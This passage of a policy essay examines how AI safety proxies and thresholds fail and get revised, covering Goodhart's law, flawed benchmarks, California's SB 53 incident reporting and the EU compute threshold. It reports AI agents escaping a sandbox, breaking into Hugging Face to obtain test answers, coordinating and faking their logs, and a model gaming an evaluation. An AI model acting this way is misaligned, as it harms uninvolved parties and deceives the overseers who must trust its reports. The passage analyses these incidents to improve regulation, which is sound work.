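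All of this can happen without anyone trying to influence the result. Often, though, people do try, and then Goodhart's law applies. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs even when everyone is honest. A test score reflects partly safety and partly luck, so a regulator who selects the highest scorers also selects the luckiest. If scores and safety are both measured in standard deviations from the average, and r is the correlation between them, then

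expected safety = r × score

If test scores have a correlation of 0.8 with safety, systems that score 3 standard deviations above the mean on the test average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in safety. If developers then train for the test and the correlation falls to 0.4, systems with the same score average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in safety.

The share of dangerous systems rises much faster than the average falls, because systems with the same score now also differ more from one another. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, safety at a given score has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Suppose that a system is dangerous when its safety is less than 1 standard deviation above average:

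| Correlation | Average safety at a score of 3 | Standard deviation of safety | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 41% |

Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. To bring the average back up to 2.4, the regulator would have to require a score of 6 (2.4 / 0.4), which about one system in a billion would reach.

In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails at very high or low ones. Among typical chatbots, those that send more patients to hospital may well be safer because they miss fewer emergencies. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital misses no emergencies but fills emergency rooms with healthy people. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the hazard. In CAST, the heart drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more patients died.

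*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone whose aims differ from the regulator's games the measure, such as a developer who trains a model on leaked questions. AI models can also game a measure, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. Secret questions and outside testers are the usual remedy for gaming, but they would not have helped in CAST, where nobody was cheating.

### Where the signs come from

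| Sign | Who is likely to see it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that passed cause harm | Victims, hospitals, insurers, courts | The standard tolerates some failures, and these are within that number |
| Dangerous systems turn up outside the rule's scope | Researchers who test models that the rule doesn't cover | The danger is one that the rule was never meant to address |
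| Two measures of the same danger disagree | Anyone who applies both to the same systems | One measure is simply noisier |
| Nearly everyone passes | The regulator | The systems have really improved |
| Near misses become more common | Developers, their employees, outsiders who notice an intrusion | People have become more willing to report them |

Disagreement between measures is especially useful because it can reveal gaming before anyone traces an injury to it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesel cars, both of a type that had passed the official laboratory test, emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions during it, so repeating the same kind of test would not have exposed the problem.

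If one applicant in ten used to fail a test and the last 30 have all passed, something has probably changed, because at the old failure rate a run that long would happen by chance only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). Either the systems have improved or developers have trained for the test. The regulator can find out which by giving recent applicants new questions of the same difficulty.

When a system causes trouble, the regulator can apply the old test to it to check whether the test still works. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), it said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy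 evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this. Five months later, agents built on newer OpenAI models broke into another company without human direction. Because the models were different, this doesn't prove the February judgement wrong. But OpenAI could run the same proxy evaluations on the newer models, and if the results also show no long-range autonomy, the evaluations don't measure it.

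### Errors in the test itself

A proxy can also fail because its questions or answer key are wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of programming ability, gives models 500 problems from real software projects and grades each solution by running automated tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed".

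Faulty tests lower scores, and problems seen in training raise them. These faults don't cancel out, because they affect different models. If the tests for 82 of the 500 problems reject correct solutions, an excellent programmer who had never seen the problems could score as low as 84 percent. A model that remembered the accepted solutions could score higher with less skill.

OpenAI audited problems that models often fail, which also limits what the audit could find. Such a sample is useful for finding tests that reject correct solutions, but less so for finding tests that accept wrong ones, since those would show up as passes. Because the sample was selected this way, the 59.4 percent fault rate can't be assumed to hold for the whole benchmark. Checking whether a test is too easy requires a sample of the passes as well.

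Epoch AI found a similar problem in FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected version, released in June, that addressed errors in 42 percent of all the problems. A wrong answer in the key lowers scores, especially those of the strongest models, because weaker ones would have failed the problem anyway. An error that lets a model guess the expected answer raises scores. The 42 percent figure doesn't separate these kinds of error, so readers can't tell from it whether a threshold based on the old scores was too high or too low, or by how much.

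Whether it is dangerous for an error to raise or lower a test's scores depends on what the test is for. If a high score triggers safeguards, an error that lowers scores can let a dangerous model through without them, whereas an error that raises scores is the dangerous kind when a high score earns a licence. An audit of a safety test should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

### The blind spot in incident reports

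Incident reports are the most direct evidence that approved systems are causing harm, but the regulator receives only those that meet the reporting threshold. If developers have to report only accidents that kill someone, a year without reports could mean that nothing dangerous happened, or equally that a hundred systems went out of control and nobody happened to die. The regulator therefore cannot tell from these reports that the threshold is too high.

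In 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential national system for reporting near misses.

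California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary will omit any incident that doesn't meet the definition, however alarming. The law also provides for a yearly review of some of its definitions, but its text, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These determine who has to report, so the review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

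That is an awkward gap in a law meant mainly to gather information. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policies. SB 53's reporting threshold had its first serious test in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI tested how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could hack. The researchers had switched off the safety classifiers and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. This was an extreme form of adversarial Goodhart, since the agents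 attacked an uninvolved company to improve a score.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. KQED reports that the company described more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff said at a security conference in August that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. A METR investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They had also faked parts of their activity logs.

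Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Pho reports in the local news site Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts in the days after OpenAI's announcement, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that none of them triggered the law either.

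Voluntary disclosure seems to work best when somebody else already knows about the incident. The public learned of this intrusion because Hugging Face noticed it and announced it first. A less watchful victim might not have, so this case doesn't show that a legal duty to disclose would add little. Pho also mentions a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

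### Which part of the definition excluded it

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | What else the law requires | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
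| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Behaviour outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

Commentators on the case cite different parts of the law. Pho summarizes SB 53 as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, which would explain why an incident during testing was excluded. The actual exemption is narrower. The law mentions evaluations only in connection with deception, and exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking within a sandbox. Nothing suggests that it was trying to get the agents to deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so the incident arguably falls outside the exemption, as Arnold and Llerena also think.

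Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee of the California State Assembly, gave a different explanation at the August hearing, saying it was "no secret" that no leading company met the law's thresholds when it passed. She may have meant the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which McCandlish also blames. The duty to report applies only to incidents involving a company's frontier models, so if both of OpenAI's models were below that threshold, SB 53 would not have required a report even if the attack had killed someone. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were below it.

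Arnold and Llerena focus mainly on harm. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, which rules out every kind of incident except deception. When they wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's finding of faked logs, which came out after the August hearing, makes deception much easier to argue. The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is still an obstacle. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest to meet, because a break-in that did little financial damage falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

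There is also a reasonable argument that the incident qualifies. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. If several hundred of them could coordinate an attack on a technology company, an attack that causes a billion dollars in damage seems more likely than before. However, the law gives no baseline for "increased" and no number for "materially", and the developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies.

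The best explanation for the incident's exclusion is therefore the requirement of serious harm or a greatly increased risk of it. This fits what a spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services told Pho, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That would be an odd answer if the reason were that OpenAI's models had used too little compute. The compute threshold may also have excluded the incident, but the testing context probably did not.

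A lower compute threshold would bring more models under SB 53, and a narrower exemption for evaluations would remove one possible excuse for not reporting, but neither change would clearly have made this incident reportable. To do that, the legislature would have to make loss of control of a model reportable even when nobody is injured. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill did not require actual harm, but it used the same compute threshold and still required an incident to have demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster, so he may be overconfident.

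In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition rather than a failure to report under SB 53. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The same week, the Governor of California announced that the state's expert group had recommended wider incident reporting.

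### What a useful report contains

A lower threshold would not be enough by itself. SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A regulator investigating why a proxy failed needs to know much more, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long the developer took to notice, and whether there were earlier warnings. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

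OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, but it limited the outside investigation of the break-in to 18 days in June and July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Their report established a good deal about the agents' behaviour but much less about why OpenAI's controls had failed.

Arnold and Llerena object to reporting rules based on concepts such as deception and loss of control, because developers often cannot tell whether these apply before an investigation. They prefer that developers report anything that is unexpected, reveals an advanced ability in a dangerous field, or exposes a security failure. People could still disagree about what is "unexpected". A simpler rule could require a report whenever a model accesses a system it has no permission to use, which an engineer can usually check in the logs the same day.

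Officials might receive so many reports that they overlook the important ones, which Bommasani and colleagues warn has happened in other fields. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping reports short for the wide category, reserving heavier duties for the narrow one, and letting companies report less urgent incidents periodically and in aggregate. The volume seems manageable for now. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents", and even if all 80 had occurred in a single year, that would be fewer than two short reports a week.

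### Writing a revision trigger

Reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. A *revision trigger* is a condition, written down in advance, that requires someone to re-examine the proxy or the threshold. It must specify what counts as an incident, who counts them, over what period, and what must happen when the count reaches the limit. Choosing the limit in advance makes it harder for a regulator to dismiss each incident as a special case.

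The limit should follow from the risk that the standard accepts. Suppose that the regulator of medical chatbots has approved 40 of them and tolerates one serious incident per chatbot every 20 years. It should then expect two serious incidents a year. If incidents occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of six or more in a year is

1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.017

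Six or more incidents would therefore occur by chance in only 1.7 percent of years. The rule could read: "If approved chatbots cause six or more serious incidents in a calendar year, the regulator must publish within 90 days its findings on whether the test or the threshold is at fault." The regulator might still conclude that nothing needs to change.

The limit has to grow with the market. If the regulator approves another 80 chatbots that are just as safe, it should expect six incidents a year, and the old trigger would go off in 55 percent of years even though the test works as well as before. The rule should specify how to recalculate the limit from the number of approved systems or, better, from how much people use them. The regulator also needs to choose the period carefully, because checking the previous twelve months every month, instead of once each calendar year, makes it more likely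 that a chance cluster of incidents will set off the trigger.

### False alarms and missing reports

A trigger that rarely goes off by mistake will also miss many real failures:

| Incidents needed in a year | False alarm when the true rate is 2 | Detection when the true rate has doubled to 4 | Detection when it has tripled to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 57% | 85% |
| 5 | 5% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 21% | 55% |

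With a limit of six, the regulator would probably fail to notice in the first year that approved chatbots had become twice as dangerous. A limit of four would catch this more often than not, but it would also trigger an unnecessary review about every seven years. If a review takes a few people a few weeks and the incidents injure patients, four is the better choice. But an agency with 20 standards, each with a limit of four, should expect nearly three false alarms a year, and its staff might stop taking them seriously. Raising each limit to six would reduce this to about one every three years.

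Under-reporting weakens detection more than chance does. If developers report only half of all incidents and the true rate triples from two to six, the regulator will receive three reports on average. A trigger set at six reports then has only an 8 percent chance of going off, compared with 55 percent if every incident were reported. A regulator who knows that half the incidents are missing can lower the trigger to four reports, which raises the chance of detection to 35 percent, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent.

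The regulator can estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing developers' reports with an independent list. If hospitals record ten serious incidents and developers reported five of them, developers are probably reporting about half. A new law or news story can make developers more willing to report, and the count may then double even though the chatbots are no more dangerous than before. Reviewers should check for this before concluding that the test has stopped working.

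Too few reports should also prompt a review. If a regulator expects two incidents a year, the chance of seeing none for three years is only about 1 in 400 (e⁻⁶). The systems may be much safer than required, in which case the threshold may be too strict, or incidents may be going unreported, perhaps because the definition of an incident excludes almost everything. If California's annual summaries turn out to be empty, officials should consider underreporting before concluding that the systems are safe.

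### Hazards that cannot wait for an incident

Counting incidents works only for harms that a society can bear several times. With an engineered pandemic, the first incident may be the disaster itself, so the trigger for hazards like this has to respond to an earlier step in the events that lead to the harm.

An AI agent that escapes its developer's control might first find a flaw in its sandbox, then gain internet access, hide its activity, enter an outside system, and only then cause serious damage. OpenAI's agents did all of these except the last. A rule requiring a review after any unauthorised internet access could have triggered one before the attack on Hugging Face, particularly since OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. A single such event is enough to justify a review, because none are expected if the controls work.

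Some triggers need no incident at all. The regulator of medical chatbots could commit itself to a review when any of these happens, with numbers that suit its own test:

- more than 95 percent of applicants pass for a year
- scores on unpublished questions average 5 points lower than scores on the official ones
- an audit finds errors in more than 5 percent of the questions
- a chatbot outside the rule's scope gives advice as dangerous as those inside it could
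- two years have passed since anyone checked the test against injuries to patients

Early triggers produce more false alarms, since most sandbox escapes will not end in catastrophe. They also depend on reports from people who could avoid a review by keeping quiet. An engineer who expects each logged near miss to get the company investigated may log fewer of them, and the count could then fall while the danger rose. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate some of their reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. It also helps if the trigger leads first to a review of the test, with penalties reserved for developers who conceal incidents.

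## Who may revise a threshold, and by what procedure

When a revision trigger is met, someone must re-examine the threshold, but they may not have the power to change it. The chatbot regulator can change the limit on missed emergencies if that limit is in its own rules, but if the limit is in a statute, the regulator can only report to the legislature, which would have to make the change. Whoever drafts a standard therefore has to decide who may change its thresholds, how fast, and on what evidence.

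### Eight procedures

| Procedure | Who decides | Usual speed | Who can block it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Elected legislature | Months to years | A minority with enough votes, a veto, the courts | Whatever persuades a majority |
| Agency rulemaking | Regulator | One to several years | Courts, or the legislature by passing a law | Published reasons and answers to public comments |
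| Delegated power | Executive body, within limits that the legislature sets | Several months to a year | The legislature, by objecting or withdrawing the power | Whatever the delegation specifies |
| Scheduled review | Regulator, often with scientific advisers | Every one to five years on paper, often later | Anyone who can delay the review | A survey of new evidence, even if nothing changes |
| Expiry date | Whoever may renew the rule | On the date | Whoever can prevent renewal | A case for renewal |
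| Automatic indexing | Nobody, once the formula is law | Usually yearly | The legislature, by changing the formula | A published index |
| Emergency order | One official or agency | Hours to weeks | A court, usually afterwards | Signs of imminent, serious harm |
| Revision by a standards body | Experts from companies and national bodies | About three years | A large enough minority of members | Broad agreement among members |

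Many standards combine several of these. American air-quality law, for example, requires a scheduled review, after which the agency makes any change through rulemaking.

An expiry date on a product's approval gives the manufacturer a reason to produce evidence, because the product leaves the market if the approval lapses. If the date applies instead to a limit that protects the public, anyone who dislikes the limit only has to stall until that protection ends. Even an approval can reach its expiry date before the evidence is ready. The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the safety assessment was late, so the European Commission extended the approval by a year. In 2023 it renewed the approval for ten more years, after governments failed to reach the necessary majority for or against.

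Indexing works well when everyone accepts the index. American companies must notify the government of mergers above a certain size, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000 and later tied to the growth of the economy. By 2025 the threshold had risen to $126.4 million without another vote. Training compute has no index this reliable. If a law divided a compute threshold by three each year to keep up with more efficient training, but efficiency only doubled each year, the threshold would be about 3.4 times too low after three years (27 / 8).

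### Changing Europe's compute threshold

The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without a new law. Article 51(3) directs it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make a change necessary. The Commission would use a *delegated act*, a measure that it adopts under a power lent to it by the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. The procedure has four steps:

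1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from each member state. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. An objection from either stops the act, but neither can amend it.
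4. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

An act adopted on 1 March could therefore apply from June, or from September if Parliament or the Council took the extra time. France and Germany, which want a higher threshold, could not block a lower one by themselves. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Otherwise the power lasts until August 2029, then renews automatically for another five years unless one of them objects.

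Article 51(3) also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold. The Commission may not be able to drop compute altogether, because delegated acts can change only the non-essential parts of an EU law. Changing the threshold's value is therefore much easier than replacing compute with another proxy.

The Act's general reviews do little to force a change in the compute threshold. Under the 2024 text, the Commission's yearly review covers the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses but not the threshold. The first full evaluation of the Act is due in August 2029, five years after it took effect. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given performance will have fallen 243-fold by then.

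### Why the number had not moved

Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission would tell governments about its plan for the threshold at a meeting on 18 September. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. It had not committed to an update by 9 April 2026, and Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability.

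The Commission may have hesitated partly because of timing. The rules for general-purpose models were to become enforceable in August 2026, and a new threshold in the spring would have changed which companies they covered just as those companies were preparing. The Commission would also have had to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher, while more efficient training was a reason to lower it.

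Meanwhile, the EU amended other parts of the Act by ordinary legislation. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, the Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, Parliament adopted them on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted them on 29 June. They entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal. A delegated act might take almost as long if Parliament or the Council used the full period for objections. The original Act took far longer, from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to publication in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

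The 2026 amendments mainly postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels only gave itself more time. Her complaint suggests that legislators could act so quickly because they could agree on a later date without agreeing on what the rules should require.

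The amendments also require the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where other product-safety laws can replace parts of the AI Act. Article 51(3) sets no such deadline for revising the compute threshold, so the Commission decides for itself when a new threshold is necessary.

### Objecting to a harmonised standard

The AI Act leaves many technical details to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. These standards may end up containing many of the pass thresholds for high-risk AI. They were late, and Mondaq lists the delay among the problems that led to the 2026 amendments.

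Under Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can challenge a standard by sending the Commission a detailed explanation of why the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirement. The Commission consults experts and then keeps, restricts or withdraws the standard's listing, and it can ask the standards body for a revision. In 2015, for example, it restricted the listing of a standard for earth-moving machinery because its rules on the driver's view around the machine were inadequate. Manufacturers could still follow those rules, but doing so no longer counted as proof that they had met the law.

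Companies, researchers and injured people cannot file a formal objection, so they have to persuade a government or Parliament to file one. The objector has to show that the standard falls short of the law, so a company can't use the procedure to remove a test merely because it is too strict.

### The power that California removed

California considered and rejected two ways of letting officials update its compute threshold. Under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have revised the definition of a covered model by regulation. A separate board would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect, according to the California Legislature.

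The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General revise the threshold by redefining "large developer". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Attorney General could have done this by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. If no new definition was ready by that date, the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have stayed in force until one was. If the Attorney General concluded that smaller companies, or companies well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, covering them would have required another law, and the Attorney General would have had to send the legislature a proposal promptly.

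By September, amendments had removed this power. The committee lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether and how to update three definitions that decide who the law covers. The department must consult academics, companies and open-source developers, and align the definitions with federal ones where that fits the law's purpose. It sends its recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to vote on them or reply.

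Requiring the legislature to approve the department's recommendations keeps elected representatives in control, but it is slow. Wiblin explains that a law California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. If the department recommended a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature agreed, the supporting evidence would be at least a year old when the threshold took effect.

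SB 53 does delegate one smaller power to the Office of Emergency Services, which may let developers follow a federal reporting rule in place of the state's, but only if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. If that stops being true, the office must withdraw its permission. The legislature was evidently willing to let officials replace one of its rules once it had limited how far they could weaken it.

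The law sets looser rules for revising companies' own frameworks, which contain the capability thresholds. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the public may learn of it only afterwards.

### The review after the 2026 incidents

After the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, Newsom ordered a separate review. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess four possible changes to the law:

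- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers
- having them check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control, in particular the incidents that companies had recently reported

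*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that Newsom's order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order also addressed the gap in SB 53's yearly review, which does not cover the definition of an incident. But while a governor can order a study and speed up agencies' work on existing laws, he can't rewrite a statute by himself.

The agency delivered its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, 59 days after the order, meeting the deadline. Its main proposal on thresholds, as the Governor of California announced, is that the state should set baseline standards that all large developers must follow. Companies now choose their own standards. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their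 unredacted findings.

This could make revision easier, because the state would decide what a model must not be able to do, and the verifiers could replace a saturated test without waiting for a new law. But a verifier might choose an easy test to keep a client. At a state senate hearing, METR's Rif Saurous said auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his remark and two of the proposed remedies. The state could revoke the licences of verifiers who are not independent enough, and consider assigning verifiers to companies itself.

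The report would also shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, and Wiblin says any loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline, because the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. The executive order mentions AI agents that had hacked other companies undetected for months, and a 48-hour deadline would not have revealed those cases sooner. The shorter deadline would help officials warn other possible victims once a developer knew.

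The state could order a model shut down at once if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once it has passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. This update is important for revision because a shutdown suggests that any test the model had passed missed something.

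None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The legislature was due back on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Lawmakers could avoid the wait until 2028 by passing an urgency measure, which takes effect when the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

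### Fifty years of particle standards

The United States has been revising its limits on airborne particles since 1971 and has changed the proxy twice. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets these limits under the Clean Air Act to protect public health. In 1977 Congress ordered the agency to review the evidence by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, with advice from an independent committee of seven scientists.

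The EPA first measured all suspended particles, including dust too coarse to get past the nose and throat. A windy farming district could therefore exceed the limit while a city with more harmful soot met it. In 1987 the agency changed to PM10, particles no more than 10 micrometres across, which can reach the airways. In 1997 it added limits for PM2.5, the finest particles, after large studies had linked them to early deaths.

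| Year of decision | What the EPA measured | Annual limit (µg/m³) | 24-hour limit (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | All suspended particles | 75 | 260 |
| 1987 | PM10 | 50 | 150 |
| 1997 | PM2.5 | 15 | 65 |
| 2006 | PM2.5 | 15 | 35 |
| 2012 | PM2.5 | 12 | 35 |
| 2020 | PM2.5 | 12 | 35 |
| 2024 | PM2.5 | 9 | 35 |

The daily PM10 limit of 150 still applies as well, but the EPA dropped the annual one in 2006.

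A lower number in this table can mean a looser limit. If PM10 made up 55 percent of a city's suspended particles, the old daily limit of 260 micrograms corresponded to 143 micrograms of PM10, so the new limit of 150 was slightly looser. If the share was 60 percent, the old limit corresponded to 156, so the new one was slightly stricter. An official who changes the proxy and the threshold together can loosen the standard without anyone noticing, unless somebody publishes the conversion.

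The EPA has rarely met its deadlines. It finished the first review in 1987, more than six years late, and the next four took ten, nine, six and eight years. By 2020 it had completed five reviews, where a strict five-year schedule would have produced nine. Environmental groups and states sued over the delays, and courts set deadlines for the decisions of 1997, 2006 and 2012. The schedule was still useful, because without a date in the statute the plaintiffs would have had much weaker grounds to sue.

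Courts have also examined the substance of the standards. In 1999, an appeals court rejected a revised PM10 limit meant for coarse particles, because PM10 also includes fine particles. In 2006, the EPA kept the annual PM2.5 limit at 15 although its scientific advisers had recommended 13 or 14. The court found in 2009 that the agency had not adequately explained its decision, and the EPA lowered the limit to 12 in its next review.

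The most recent change shows how fragile the process can be. In February 2024, the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9, estimating that this would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. Several states and industry groups sued. In January 2025, under a new administration, the agency dismissed every member of its scientific committee. That November, it asked the appeals court to strike down the new limit, arguing that the previous leadership had not carried out the full review the law requires. The limit stayed in force while the court considered the request. If the court agreed, the limit would return to 12 without anyone having to show that 12 is safe.

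### Planned adaptation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, call a programme adaptive by plan if it both revises its rules when relevant knowledge appears and takes steps to produce that knowledge. They surveyed American environmental, health and safety regulation and found few programmes that do both. The EPA's particle standards are one of their examples. After the 1997 decision, Congress paid for a large research programme on fine particles and had the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, recommend research priorities. The EPA could therefore base its later decisions on studies the government had commissioned for that purpose.

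Neither of the AI laws fully meets this definition. Under SB 53, California collects incident reports and safety frameworks, but the officials who study them can only recommend changes. In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold, but Article 51(3) does not require it to investigate whether models above 10²⁵ FLOP are more dangerous than those below. The Commission could fill this gap by having its AI Office test a sample of models on both sides of the threshold every year and publish the results. California would need a new law to give officials the power to change the threshold.

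### Certainty, speed and control

The main argument for making a threshold hard to change is that companies plan around it. A developer that plans a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP expects to stay below the EU's threshold. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ halfway through the run, the developer would have to carry out risk assessments it had not budgeted for. Frequent changes also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers to keep track of them.

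However, leaving an outdated threshold in place does not give companies certainty either. Since at least July 2025, AI companies have known that Europe's threshold might change, but not when or in which direction. Companies mainly need to know when the threshold can change and by how much, so a yearly decision on a fixed date, with several months' notice before it applies, would probably be easier to plan for than a threshold that might change at any time.

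Legislatures have good reason to keep the decision about how much danger the public must accept, since agency officials are not elected, but this does not require them to set every number. A legislature could decide that the law should cover every model able to give novices serious help with a biological weapon, and leave an agency to work out which compute threshold or test score would cover those models. The agency can do so only if the law states its purpose clearly. An agency told only to keep a compute threshold "up to date" could justify moving it in either direction.

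Experts can be subject to political pressure, as the dismissal of the EPA's committee shows. A legislature can reduce the damage by limiting how much any one decision can change. For example, it could let an agency move a compute threshold by up to a factor of three a year in either direction, require the agency to publish its evidence, and give itself three months to object. A larger change, or a different proxy, would need a new law. That limit would have let the threshold keep up with the estimates of training efficiency discussed earlier, while preventing an agency under pressure from industry from abolishing it in one step.

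### Should loosening need more evidence?

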